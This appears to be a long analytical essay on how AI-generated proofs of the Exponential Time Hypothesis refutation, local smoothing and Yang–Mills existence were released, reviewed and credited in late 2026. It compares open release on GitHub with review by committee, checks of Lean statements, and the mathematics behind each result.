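OpenAI had also kept the physics result unreleased for much longer than the others. By 张's dates, its model produced the prose proof for Yang–Mills theory on 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and the proof for quantum chromodynamics on 18 September. The Lean version followed on 16 October. The announcement came 47 days after the first proof, compared with ten days for ETH and eight for local smoothing. The Lean proof was unfinished for the first 37 of those days, which may explain much of the wait. The committee's hold added to a delay of several weeks, during which AGMAI had asked labs to release significant results as soon as possible.

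For ETH, the organised review began with publication. In an open letter that 张 quotes, the three shepherds wrote that nobody should take their involvement as certification of the claim. They said a result this important needs independent scrutiny by people who can reconstruct it, challenge it and build on it. Other people can only do that if they have the proof, so the request for full release follows from the letter. The physics committee also worried about appearing to endorse an unchecked claim, but drew the opposite conclusion.

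### Payment and secrecy

杨, 张 and Pearl report no fee for the shepherds and no confidentiality agreement. The only payment in 杨's account is for the ETH conference. The physics committee describes withholding the proofs as its own judgement call, and on 25 November it published everything it had. A strict duty of confidentiality to OpenAI would have ruled out publication unless the company had waived it.

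On 15 October, eleven days before the announcement, the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics and science, launched a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with the rapid rise of AI in their field. OpenAI pledged $5 million of this, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). Anthropic is the third partner. The $15 million combines "funding and resources", so it may not all be cash.

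The money is for mathematicians who review AI-produced results and develop them further (Stenlund, 2026, *OpenAI försöker blidka arga matematiker*). Stenlund reports that people see the criticism of OpenAI as one reason for the donation. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) makes the same connection in its headline. Directly below the headline is the Association for Human Mathematics' complaint that nobody had asked for this work.

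The foundation announced the pledge before OpenAI's models had produced the proofs on ETH or local smoothing, so it would be wrong to read it as payment for the October shepherds. One physics shepherd, Klebanov, leads a research collaboration that the Simons Foundation funds, but that is a separate project on confinement and strings, and I don't think the connection matters.

The pledge looks like a response to AGMAI, which had asked labs to pay for the work of understanding and let existing nonprofit institutions decide where the money goes. A foundation that already funds mathematicians is an obvious choice for that. The ETH conference fits the advice less well because OpenAI is paying for a meeting about its own result, though the shepherds asked for the conference.

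### Local smoothing goes straight to GitHub

OpenAI's post implies that each result had its shepherds, but for mathematics the press reports describe little more than an upload to GitHub. 杨's fuller account reconciles the two. OpenAI's model produced the proof of local smoothing on 18 October, and the Lean version was ready the next day. OpenAI then contacted outside experts about setting up a collaboration around the result. They advised it to publish the proof directly, in the same way as the 6 October papers, and it did.

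On the mathematics route, experts advised putting the files online, but they seem to have done little else. 杨 and 张 both name the people leading the ETH and physics work, but neither names anyone for local smoothing, or describes a group to check the proof or a conference to discuss it. "Adviser" therefore seems a better word than "shepherd" for these experts.

The advice may have been good, because anyone could start reading the proof at once and no small group got a long head start. But no specific person had agreed to read it, and it joined a repository that already held 719 manuscripts in mid-October, by EconoTimes' count, after OpenAI had withdrawn three. Anonymous advisers also can't answer questions about the proof or take blame if the announcement overstates it.

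A statement check would have had many details to verify in Sogge's conjecture. Mathematicians measure how sharply a wave is focused by raising its height to a power *p*, adding up the result over all of space, and taking the *p*-th root. The larger *p* is, the more the tallest peaks count. To keep this quantity under control at every moment, the starting wave must be smooth enough to have (*d* − 1)(1/2 − 1/*p*) derivatives in *d* dimensions, for *p* above 2. The conjecture is that if the sum also runs over a stretch of time, the wave needs almost 1/*p* fewer derivatives, for every *p* from 2*d*/(*d* − 1) upwards.

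In three dimensions, that means every *p* from 3 upwards. Mathematicians have known the result for *p* of 4 or more since 2015. A formal theorem that covered only those values would therefore be true and sound right when described in words, but it would contain nothing new. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's theorem has this defect, but ruling it out requires a reader who knows the subject.

The theorem's consequences need reading too. Besides Kakeya, local smoothing implies Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem in harmonic analysis, which studies how to break functions down into simple waves. Roughly, the restriction conjecture is about when it makes sense to pick out only the waves whose frequencies lie on a curved surface, such as a sphere. Mathematicians proved both implications long before October, so if OpenAI's theorem is the full local smoothing conjecture in every dimension,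 Kakeya and restriction follow from published mathematics.

张 reported that all three results still awaited independent verification by academics at the time of the announcement. Neither 张 nor 杨 quotes a mathematician on the local smoothing proof, whereas two outsiders had posted simpler versions of the ETH proof within two days. The local smoothing proof may take longer to absorb because it is a harmonic analysis proof built around a new differential equation, but the ETH result also had three well-known people asking others to examine it.

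The press in China had a more personal angle. Hong Wang, who proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture with Joshua Zahl in 2025, is Chinese. The headline of 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026) means roughly "Wang's conjecture, cleared by AI overnight", although Wang did not pose the conjecture. The article says that a celebrated human breakthrough became a special case of an AI result in about a year and a half, which is literally true because OpenAI's result covers every dimension. An attribution check would still have to determine how much the new proof draws on Wang's earlier work.

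OpenAI mainly wanted people to contribute understanding, and it had not announced anyone to organise that on the mathematics route. 爱范儿 also described a historic reversal, in which mathematicians stop looking for proofs and start verifying the ones that AI finds. This gets the division of labour slightly wrong, because checking that a formal proof is valid is the part a computer does best.

### A tyrant with a water supply

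Pearl was sceptical of the plan in a report for Gizmodo published on the evening of the announcement. Pearl wrote that, "taken to extremes", it could resemble the way Immortan Joe, the warlord in *Mad Max: Fury Road*, controls the water and releases a little of it to a thirsty crowd.

The comparison is unfair for two of the routes, because anyone could download the proofs on ETH and local smoothing that day without going through a shepherd. It fits the physics result better, although the five academics who controlled access to it had not asked for that role. The DoNews column was blunter about that result. Its one-line summary says that OpenAI dared to answer only half the question, because the mass gap was still open, and the column ends by saying that even "half" is a polite description of a proof that nobody had confirmed and the public could not see.

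## The Exponential Time Hypothesis: a public proof with an organised review

On the computer science route, the organised review came after the proof was made public. Within two days of the release, people outside the review had published a second refutation, two simpler proofs and a check of the formal statement.

### Ten days in October

According to 张, OpenAI's model finished the prose proof on 16 October and the Lean version the next day. OpenAI dated the manuscript 17 October and revised it on 25 October, the day before the release. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) gives 17 October as the date OpenAI posted the manuscript, but outsiders first saw it on 26 October.

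During those ten days few people knew that ETH was false. OpenAI's staff knew, and the three shepherds, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams, learned of it at some point in that period. Some people at Anthropic also knew. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that one of the company's internal Claude models found its own algorithm on 16 October, the same day as OpenAI's model. The Claude model wrote 14 million tokens, roughly ten million words, with no human input.

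Other specialists carried on as usual. Aaronson heard about the refutation from students who came to the office (Aaronson, 2026). William Gasarch, Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi had just published a book that covers hardness results based on ETH. Fortnow, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Gasarch, called the book "badly timed". Ten days' notice would not have saved it, and no one else seems to have lost much by the wait.

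### The hypothesis and the new running time

Let *n* be the number of variables in a 3-SAT formula and *L* its length. *Running-Time Lower Bounds* (2026) states the original hypothesis as the claim that, for some constant *c* > 0, no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(*cn*) · *L*^(O(1)). The factor *L*^(O(1)) stands for any fixed power of *L*, which matters little next to an exponential.

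Under ETH, the same *c* has to hold against every algorithm. To refute ETH, it is therefore enough to find, for each *c* > 0, an algorithm that runs within 2^(*cn*), even if the algorithm differs for each *c*. OpenAI's model found a single algorithm that runs within 2^(*cn*) for every *c* > 0 once *n* is large enough. This also refutes uniform ETH, a weaker version that says only that no single algorithm can do this.

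The running time, for a formula with *n* variables and *m* conditions, is

(*n* + *m*)^(O(1)) · 2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))).

The result holds for conditions of any fixed size, not just three variables, so it also refutes the strong version of the hypothesis (SETH). SETH is the claim that the time needed to solve *k*-SAT, where each condition involves *k* variables, gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ as *k* grows. The algorithm counts the solutions as well as deciding whether there is one.

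The O in the exponent hides a constant, *C*. Dividing the exponent by *n* leaves *C* · log log *n* / √(log *n*), and ETH fails if this fraction eventually drops below every *c*. Write *x* for log *n*, and the fraction becomes *C* · log *x* / √*x*. A logarithm grows more slowly than a square root, so the fraction shrinks towards zero. It does so very slowly, as the exponents for two possible values of *C* show (with natural logarithms, as in OpenAI's paper):

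| Number of variables | Exponent if *C* = 1 | Exponent if *C* = 3 | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.71*n* | 2.12*n* | *n* |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.36*n* | 1.08*n* | *n* |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.16*n* | 0.48*n* | *n* |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.07*n* | 0.20*n* | *n* |

Suppose someone claims that ETH holds with *c* = 0.1. With *C* = 1, the algorithm runs faster than 2^(0.1*n*) once *n* exceeds about 10³⁵¹⁷. For *c* = 0.02 and the same *C*, *n* must exceed a number with about 182,000 digits. A larger *C* raises these thresholds, but they always exist.

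### How the algorithm counts solutions

Dias and Lima explain the method in the main text of OpenAI's paper with a toy example. It has three true-or-false variables, *x*, *y* and *z*, and two conditions: *x* or *y* is true, and *y* or *z* is true. Five of the eight possible combinations meet both. If the conditions had no variable in common, one could count the combinations that meet each condition separately and multiply the results. In a larger formula, splitting 100 variables into two unconnected halves would leave 2 × 2⁵⁰ combinations to try instead of 2¹⁰⁰. But both conditions here involve *y*, and in a hard formula the conditions connect all the variables.

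The algorithm avoids this problem by changing the formula a little at a time. True counts as 1 and false as 0, and each condition scores 1 if a choice meets it and 0 if not. Multiplying the two scores for each of the eight choices and adding the products gives 5, the number of solutions. The algorithm then replaces *y* in the second condition with (1 − *T*)*y* + *Tz*, where *T* is a number. The formula is unchanged at *T* = 0, but at *T* = 1 the second condition becomes "*z* or *z*", which no longer involves *y*. Three choices of *x* and *y* then meet the first condition and one choice of *z* meets the second, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3.

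For other values of *T* the total is 5 − 2*T*, which is a straight line. Anyone who knows its height of 3 at *T* = 1 and its slope of −2 can follow the line back to *T* = 0 and read off the answer, 5, without counting the original, tangled formula directly.

A large formula gives a curve instead of a line, so the algorithm needs several values of *T*, along with the curve's rates of change at each. It also cannot cut every link at once, so it divides the variables into groups and lets conditions refer to other groups only through summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true. It then goes through every combination of summary values. Smaller groups are quicker to count but need more summaries, and using fewer summaries requires more rates of change, which are slow to compute. OpenAI's model found a construction in which the counting, the summaries and the rates of change each take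 well under 2ⁿ steps for large enough *n*. An appendix reaches the slightly better headline bound by combining small tables of numbers along a network instead.

### Why nothing will run faster

OpenAI's paper does not give the value of *C*. Dias and Lima calculated that if *C* is 2, the general bound beats trying every choice only for formulas with more than about 10³² variables, and that if *C* is 3, the threshold rises to about 10¹²⁶, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

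They then traced the constants through the appendix. For formulas with a limited number of conditions per variable, the proof guarantees an improvement on brute force only when the total number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits. No computer could ever store a formula that large, although the number itself would fit in about 125 megabytes.

The algorithm might in principle run faster than its proof guarantees. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien examined the algorithm itself the day after the release. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the appendix's algorithm tries every choice whenever the formula has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, a number with over 39,000 digits. For the algorithm in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10¹⁰) variables, so both algorithms use brute force on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

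Others have tried to lower such thresholds, as in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026). Fortnow does not expect this to help anyone solve real problems, and predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind practical SAT solvers. These solvers derive a new condition from each dead end to avoid repeating the mistake. The refutation still holds, because ETH is a claim about how running time grows as formulas get larger without limit.

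### What the Lean theorem proves

The slightly weaker bound in OpenAI's Lean theorem still refutes ETH, because any exponent that becomes negligible compared with *n* does. The method with the sliding *T* illustrates this. Its exponent has an extra factor of log log *n*, and with a hidden constant of 1 it drops permanently below *n* only at around 10²³⁹⁰ variables, whereas the headline exponent with the same constant is below *n* almost from the start. Both exponents still go to zero when divided by *n*.

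Szeider also compared the Lean statement with the announced result and found that it correctly states what OpenAI intended, but for a weaker, still subexponential bound. OpenAI had not recruited him, and he published this check within a day of getting the files. Checking the statement is a fairly small job for ETH because satisfiability is easy to define. It did not require reading thousands of lines of new definitions, as it would for the Hodge conjecture.

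The Lean theorem falls slightly short of the headline exponent, so the exact value depends on the prose proof. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (MIT Hardness Group, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) provides other evidence for that value, reporting that Anthropic's algorithm has the same exponent.

### The group around Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams

In their open letter, the three shepherds had declined to certify the proof and had invited other researchers to join an open review. Their independence is open to question, because OpenAI chose them and Fortnow's post describes the arrangement as a partnership "to verify and study the proof". But it matters less than it might have, because they gave up most of their control by getting all the files released. If they had been too kind to the proof, any complexity theorist could have shown it with a week's work. The conference they asked OpenAI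 to fund is more of a concern, because researchers may be less inclined to criticise a company at an event it has paid for, although they can publish objections without attending.

The letter did not set a date for a verdict. On 7 November the technology site ShiftDelete.Net published *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). The group does not appear to have issued a formal verdict by early December.

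The clearest sign of work since the letter is a technical note on what might replace ETH. Brunner and colleagues attribute it to "the ETH Group at UC San Diego". That group is probably the shepherds' group or part of it, since Impagliazzo and Paturi are at the same university.

The note is about Weak ETH, the hypothesis that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithm does not refute it, because for large *n* the algorithm's exponent is bigger than *n* to any fixed power below 1, such as *n*^0.99. Pasin Manurangsi had proposed the same idea under another name on 27 October, in a revision of an existing paper, and had shown that for 3-SAT it makes no difference whether one measures a formula by its variables alone or by its variables and conditions together. The San Diego group extended the argument to conditions of any fixed size of three or more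 variables, and showed that the resulting versions of Weak ETH are equivalent.

This work is useful because researchers need to know which version of a hypothesis they can safely build on. But it follows the lead of somebody outside the group, and it discusses what comes after ETH rather than reporting on OpenAI's proof.

### What people outside the group did

Anthropic posted its refutation late in the evening of 26 October, California time. The company already had the algorithm, so access to OpenAI's files cannot explain how Claude found it. OpenAI's announcement may well explain the timing, though, because Anthropic's paper mentions OpenAI's claim to a similar result. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reported the next day that both companies had supplied Lean versions.

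The second proof makes it much harder to argue that OpenAI should have withheld its own. Two models can find the same algorithm on the same day, so a company cannot count on being the only one to have it. If the shepherds had spent a month checking in private, the public could still have read Anthropic's refutation, and OpenAI would have looked as if it had something to hide. Withholding carried that risk even if nobody at OpenAI knew it in advance.

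Anthropic was open about its staff's limited understanding of the proof. Hexagon, the preprint site where the paper appeared, labels the text as primarily AI-generated and gives the level of human understanding as "some parts", although Anthropic's researchers had worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

O'Donnell and Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October. Both deliberately gave up the best possible bound to make the argument easier to follow, since a proof that doesn't establish the exact rate can leave out a good deal of technical machinery.

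O'Donnell's paper also mentions a corollary that Bernardo Subercaseaux had pointed out on X. It concerns nondeterministic machines, theoretical computers that always guess right if a right guess exists. An ordinary machine can imitate *T* steps of one by trying every guess, in time 2^(O(*T*)). Subercaseaux observed that the new algorithm lowers the exponent to O(*T* (log log *T*)³ / √(log *T*)) for multitape Turing machines, the standard model. The saving is tiny, but it applies to everything these machines can do in *T* steps, whereas OpenAI's theorem is about satisfiability.

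People soon used the theorem on other problems too. *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* (2026) builds on it to address the problem of choosing items so that each of several given sets contains exactly one of them. It cites two manuscripts on related problems, both dated 29 October, three days after the release.

The larger task was to find out what remained of the research that had assumed ETH. Brunner and colleagues, who include Demaine, returned to a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt had proposed in 1990, nine years before ETH, and proved it equivalent to Weak ETH. They then showed how to convert old results, such as the one for vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few points in a network as possible so that every link touches at least one of them. ETH implied that solving this problem takes time exponential in the number of points, *n*. The older hypothesis still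 rules out a running time of 2^(*n*^*c*) for any fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.99. Many other results survive with a similarly small loss, so Brunner and colleagues had good reason to object to a *WIRED* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant".

The proofs also kept getting easier. By 28 November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page refutation that they describe as elementary and self-contained. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas are their own but that ChatGPT was "invaluable" in exploring definitions and proof approaches.

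### Was the group needed?

Lean had checked the proof, Szeider had checked the statement, and a rival company had another proof, so the organised review was not needed to establish that ETH is false. On 28 October Fortnow had not verified the argument personally but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast", and few specialists seem to have disagreed.

The files might also have been released without the group. The shepherds deserve credit for asking for the release, but OpenAI had put hundreds of papers on GitHub three weeks earlier without any shepherds, and its unnamed advisers on local smoothing told it to do the same again.

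The case for the group is that volunteers do the jobs they like. They get some credit for a shorter proof or a new corollary, but very little for checking someone else's sixty pages line by line. Szeider expressly did not judge whether OpenAI's proof was correct. Dias and Lima assumed the proofs were correct, and on 1 November another post on Computational Complexity (2026) began by saying that it would do the same for the proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic. This was reasonable, since a Lean certificate was available, but it means that a paper can prompt a lot of work and still go largely unread.

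It seems that nobody needs to read OpenAI's original proof any more to understand why ETH fails. A student should probably start with O'Donnell, or with Mazor and Pass, and the original may end up as a historical document.

It does not work for deciding credit, because somebody has to read both companies' papers and compare them with each other and with earlier human work. Anthropic's paper alone lists 92 references. Dias and Lima trace the general idea of counting with polynomials back to Leslie Valiant's research on the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers, but they were explaining an algorithm, not auditing OpenAI's citations. The job is slow and likely to annoy people who receive less credit than they expected. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams have the standing to do it and had already raised the question of credit in their letter.

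| Job | From the organised group | From people outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the statement | Part of the scrutiny it called for | Szeider, 27 October |
| Reviewing the written proof | An invitation to an open review | Partial readings, such as Dias and Lima on the constants |
| Assigning credit | An invitation to discuss how to do it | Surveys of related work |
| Explaining the result | A request for a conference | O'Donnell, Kintali, Dias and Lima, Mazor and Pass |
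| Working out the consequences | Probably the San Diego note on Weak ETH | Subercaseaux, Manurangsi, Brunner and colleagues |

The left-hand column lists mostly plans, which is reasonable after less than six weeks. A conference takes months to organise, and a careful judgement about credit could take longer. The files are already public, so nobody has to wait for the group to finish.

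## The Yang–Mills committee: holding the proof back to check it

Szeider could check OpenAI's formal statement on ETH within a day because the files were public. Only OpenAI and the physics committee had the Yang–Mills files, so the committee's five members compared the formal theorem with OpenAI's claim themselves. On 10 November, 15 days after the announcement, they published the Lean proof of the pure theory and accepted that the theory exists. They had also found that the formal theorem was slightly weaker than OpenAI's claim, and that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

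### The five members

OpenAI approached David Gross, who put together the rest of the committee, according to 4 gravitons. OpenAI seems to have picked only the chair directly, although picking the chair gives it a good deal of influence over the committee. Gross is a permanent member of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, California, which published the committee's statements.

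Gross won his Nobel Prize for a 1973 calculation with Frank Wilczek that physicists accept but that does not prove the theory exists. 4 gravitons says Gross isn't known for this kind of mathematical work, and thinks OpenAI wanted the approval of "a pillar of the theoretical physics community". That is plausible, but Gross's standing would also have made a negative verdict very embarrassing for the company.

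Arthur Jaffe has the most direct experience with proofs of this kind. Around 1970, he and James Glimm constructed some of the first quantum field theories in which particles provably interact, though in hypothetical worlds with fewer than four dimensions. In the 1980s, Jaffe, Tadeusz Bałaban and John Imbrie wrote papers on a simpler relative of Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI's proof follows Bałaban's approach.

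Michael Douglas had long followed progress on the problem, but 4 gravitons describes the other two members, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, as mathematically savvy physicists with no direct connection to it that the blogger knows of. This is a little harsh, since both have worked on Yang–Mills theories for decades, though they mostly study how such theories behave and assume the theories exist.

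The committee included no one who had recently worked through Bałaban's papers line by line, such as Jonathan Dimock, who has written long expositions of the method for simpler theories. Bałaban's papers are notoriously hard to read, so such a person would have been useful, especially for the attribution check. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues said they would recruit more experts.

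### Promises and dates

KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, the first of the committee's four statements, describes the committee's task as interpreting an AI result on quantum chromodynamics and completions of the Standard Model. The existence of the pure theory is only a "subproblem" of that task. The committee's choice to start with the subproblem was sensible because the theories with matter contain the same kind of force fields and add further difficulties.

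The committee also said at the start that it had a responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. Douglas and colleagues later explained that they wanted a policy they could apply to anyone, not only OpenAI. Famous problems attract many wrong proofs, and a physicist who circulated every unsolicited proof would soon lend credibility to wrong ones.

The policy's effect depends on who decides when to publish, though. The committee later offered to look at other work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory and received several submissions. Their authors could publish whenever they liked, so a three-month check would not have to delay a paper. But OpenAI had left publication to the committee, so a slow check kept its proof from everyone else.

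The second statement, on 3 November, was a progress report. Douglas and colleagues wrote that they were concentrating on the Lean proof of the pure theory and hoped to finish "very soon". They attached their rules and procedures as a separate document. The committee's statements themselves contain these commitments:

- to check an important claim before distributing it
- to follow a policy that could apply to any author
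- to issue updates periodically
- to announce any release of AI-produced material a full day in advance
- to release the Lean proof as soon as the check was complete, "hopefully next week".

The last of these was a hope with no fixed deadline. But the new plan required less than the original, which 4 gravitons describes as withholding the result until the team had checked it and written a decent explanation. The Lean proof no longer had to wait for the explanation. Lausson (2026) reported on 5 November, in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, that the written proof, which runs to 1,147 pages, did have to wait. The French headline attributes the promise to pressure from mathematicians.

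The committee kept to this schedule. *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the committee announced the release on Monday 9 November and that the proof appeared on GitHub the next day, with part of it still missing. The announcement probably came in the committee's third statement, and the missing part was probably the 1,147 pages. *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian explainer, also dates the committee's positive assessment to 10 November.

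| Date | OpenAI had | The committee had | The public had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | A written proof for the pure theory | No reported access | Nothing |
| 18 September | Also a written proof for quantum chromodynamics | No reported access | Nothing |
| 16 October | Also the Lean version | No reported access | Nothing |
| 26 October | All the proofs it announced | Proof material from OpenAI | OpenAI's description of the results |
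| 3 November | The same | A nearly finished check of the Lean proof for the pure theory | A progress report |
| 9 November | The same | A finished check | A day's notice of the release |
| 10 November | The same | Other material that it had not yet assessed | The Lean proof for the pure theory and the committee's assessment |
| 25 November | The same, and possibly more | Nothing that the public lacked | Everything the committee had |

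The public got the Lean proof 25 days after OpenAI did, and 15 of those days fell after the announcement. The public waited 77 days for the written proof of the pure theory, and OpenAI was responsible for the first 47.

### From a grid to a theory

To see what the committee had to check, it helps to know what "constructing" a quantum field theory involves. The end product is a collection of correlation functions. These are averages of products of the field's values at several points, and they contain everything the theory predicts. In a physics textbook, the average of a quantity *O* is

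⟨*O*⟩ = ∫ *O*(*A*) e^(−*S*(*A*)) d*A* / ∫ e^(−*S*(*A*)) d*A*, with *S*(*A*) = (1/2*g*²) ∫ tr *F*².

Here *A* is one possible configuration of the field over all of space and time. *F* is its curvature, which measures the strength of the field, and *g* sets how strongly the force carriers interact. Configurations where the field is weak count for more in the average than those where it is strong. The formula treats time as a fourth direction of space, a standard trick that mathematicians can reverse at the end. The symbol d*A* stands for adding up over all configurations evenly, but no such sum exists, because the field has infinitely many points and so infinitely many numbers to vary.

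In 1974 Kenneth Wilson replaced continuous space and time with a grid of points inside a finite box. The field becomes one matrix for each link between neighbouring points. If the matrices come from SU(3), the group that describes the strong force, eight numbers specify each one. A grid with ten points along each side has 10,000 points and 40,000 links in four dimensions, so a configuration is a list of 320,000 numbers. The average is now an ordinary integral, very large but well defined.

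The mathematician then has to make the grid infinitely fine and the box infinitely large. While the grid gets finer, *g* has to change too. For a group SU(*N*) and grid spacing *a*, the leading approximation is

1/*g*² ≈ (11*N*/24π²) · ln(1/*a*Λ),

where Λ is a fixed scale that the theory itself determines. For SU(3), 1/*g*² rises by about 0.32 each time the spacing shrinks tenfold, so *g* slowly falls to zero. This is asymptotic freedom, the effect Gross helped discover. If *g* stayed the same, anything ten grid steps wide would remain ten steps wide, and would shrink to nothing along with the grid.

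Bałaban's method handles a fine grid in stages. Each stage averages the field over small blocks of points, which gives a coarser grid with a more complicated formula for *S*. If each stage doubles the spacing, a grid with a millionth of the desired spacing takes 20 stages. The number of stages grows without limit as the grid gets finer, so the proof has to control the errors over any number of stages. In the 1980s Bałaban did this for the denominator of the formula above, in a box of fixed size, but a theory also needs the numerator for every quantity *O* it predicts.

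OpenAI's proof also starts from a grid and makes it finer. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, reports that earlier attempts ran into difficulty when passing from the grid to continuous space and time, and that the committee judged that OpenAI's construction could make this step for the pure theory.

The proof must also show that the averages found in the limit describe a possible quantum world. Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader gave the standard conditions for this in the 1970s. One is that shifting or rotating all the points together does not change the averages. A square grid looks the same only after quarter turns, so the proof has to show that other rotations also leave the averages unchanged in the limit. Another condition, reflection positivity, ensures that the theory never predicts a negative probability. Other conditions cover how fast the averages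 may grow, the order of the points, and what happens when groups of points move far apart. If all the conditions hold, a theorem lets mathematicians turn the averages back into a quantum theory with real time.

### Why the axioms are not enough

A theory can satisfy all these conditions without being Yang–Mills theory. The simplest case is a free theory, in which particles pass through each other without any effect. One example is eight copies of the electromagnetic field with no charges present. This theory obeys the axioms and has eight kinds of force carrier, as the strong force does, but the carriers don't interact with one another. Mathematicians have understood free theories for decades, so a formal theorem asserting only that some theory obeys the axioms would contain nothing new.

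Starting from an interacting theory on a grid is not enough either, because the interaction can disappear in the limit. Physicists had long suspected that this happens to a simple four-dimensional model called φ⁴, and Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved it in 2021 for limits of a standard grid version. Asymptotic freedom is the main reason to expect the interaction to survive in Yang–Mills theory, but that still requires a proof.

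The official prize problem anticipates this. Jaffe and Witten, in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, ask for a "non-trivial" theory, and they add conditions that tie it to Yang–Mills theory in particular. Each condition excludes something that would otherwise qualify:

| What the construction must provide | What could pass without it |
|---|---|
| Correlation functions that satisfy the axioms | A set of averages that is not a quantum theory at all |
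| Particles that interact | Eight independent copies of electromagnetism |
| Fields that correspond to the allowed combinations of the curvature *F* | An interacting theory of some other field |
| Short-distance behaviour that agrees with asymptotic freedom | A theory whose force has the wrong strength at short distances |
| A proof for every compact simple gauge group | A proof for one convenient group, such as SU(2) |

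Douglas and colleagues write that OpenAI's formal theorem was "initially a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed is Yang–Mills theory. They objected only to the identification of the theory, which suggests that the axioms were in order. The committee's statement does not say what was missing, but the theorem probably omitted, or stated too loosely, a condition on the interaction, the fields or the short-distance behaviour.

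The gap in the code was small, but it potentially made a large difference to what had been verified. OpenAI had announced the existence of a particular theory that physicists have used for fifty years. Without the missing condition, the computer had verified only that a theory with certain properties exists, and readers had to trust that it was the right one.

4 gravitons had not expected Yang–Mills to be the next prize problem solved by AI, because it looked like a social problem as well as a mathematical one. The field seemed full of competing assumptions, so a solution that convinced one person might seem totally unsatisfactory to another. Jaffe co-wrote the official problem statement, so his agreement should help settle such arguments, although it does not bind the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize.

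### How a proof can pass a stronger test

The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues do not describe the tests in the November statement.

Suppose somebody announces a construction of the positive square root of 2, and the formal theorem is

there is a number *x* with *x*² = 2.

The theorem is true but too weak for the announcement, because −√2 would do just as well. A theorem of this form gives a reader no information about *x* beyond the property it lists. The construction itself contains more. It might start with the interval from 1 to 2, cut it in half, keep the half that contains the answer, and repeat. The result must then lie between 1 and 2, so a reviewer can write the stronger statement

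there is a number *x* with *x*² = 2 and *x* > 0

and prove it with a few extra lines.

If the author had built −√2 instead, those extra lines would not exist, and the reviewer would have to reject the claim or ask for a different construction. A stronger test can therefore distinguish a badly worded theorem from a construction of the wrong thing. OpenAI's proof passed, so the model had built the right theory and the weakness was in the theorem's wording.

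If the committee's tests were also formal statements, passing one would have meant writing down a further property that Yang–Mills theory must have, then proving from facts already in the Lean files that the averages constructed in OpenAI's proof have it. Lean's kernel would have checked that derivation. People would still have had to agree that the list of properties was long enough, which is a judgement about physics.

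Such a list is hard to write. The requirement about short distances, for instance, is easy to state informally, but a formal version has to specify which averages should agree with the textbook formula, how closely, and as which distances shrink. If the formal requirement is too weak, other theories will also satisfy it, and if it is too strong, a valid construction might fail because the requirement includes something nobody has proved about Yang–Mills theory.

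### Accepting a proof without understanding it

The experts also checked the code's dependencies and whether it ran, according to Antipov. These checks largely overlap with Buzzard's four questions about AI-written Lean. Two days after the committee published its assessment, Xena noted that nobody had yet applied such tests systematically to OpenAI's large release of 6 October. The committee had five reviewers for one theorem, a much easier job than checking 722 papers.

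The committee was also comparing the Lean version with the written proof, a sensible precaution after the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes case. But the proof is 1,147 pages long, and a reader who started on the day of the announcement would have had to read about 76 pages a day to finish by 10 November. Referees often take months over a difficult 50-page paper.

Antipov reports that the committee studied the code with help from Astra, one of OpenAI's models, and acknowledged that it still did not fully understand the code. Astra is a capable assistant for this. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent of a set of unpublished research problems collected by Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and colleagues. Each problem takes top physicists about a day.

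That test measures whether a model can find a known answer. Judging whether a definition captures what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory is a different skill, and there is no known answer to check the judgment against. OpenAI also made both Astra and the model that wrote the proof, so Astra may miss the same errors that model did. A second check by another company's model would have been useful.

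None of this affects whether the proof is valid, since the kernel's check doesn't depend on anyone understanding it. A mistaken explanation from Astra could lead a reviewer to approve something wrong only in the definitions and the final statement. Those are a small part of the whole, and five physicists could reasonably read them without a model's help. The committee could therefore honestly accept the theorem while admitting that it did not fully follow the proof.

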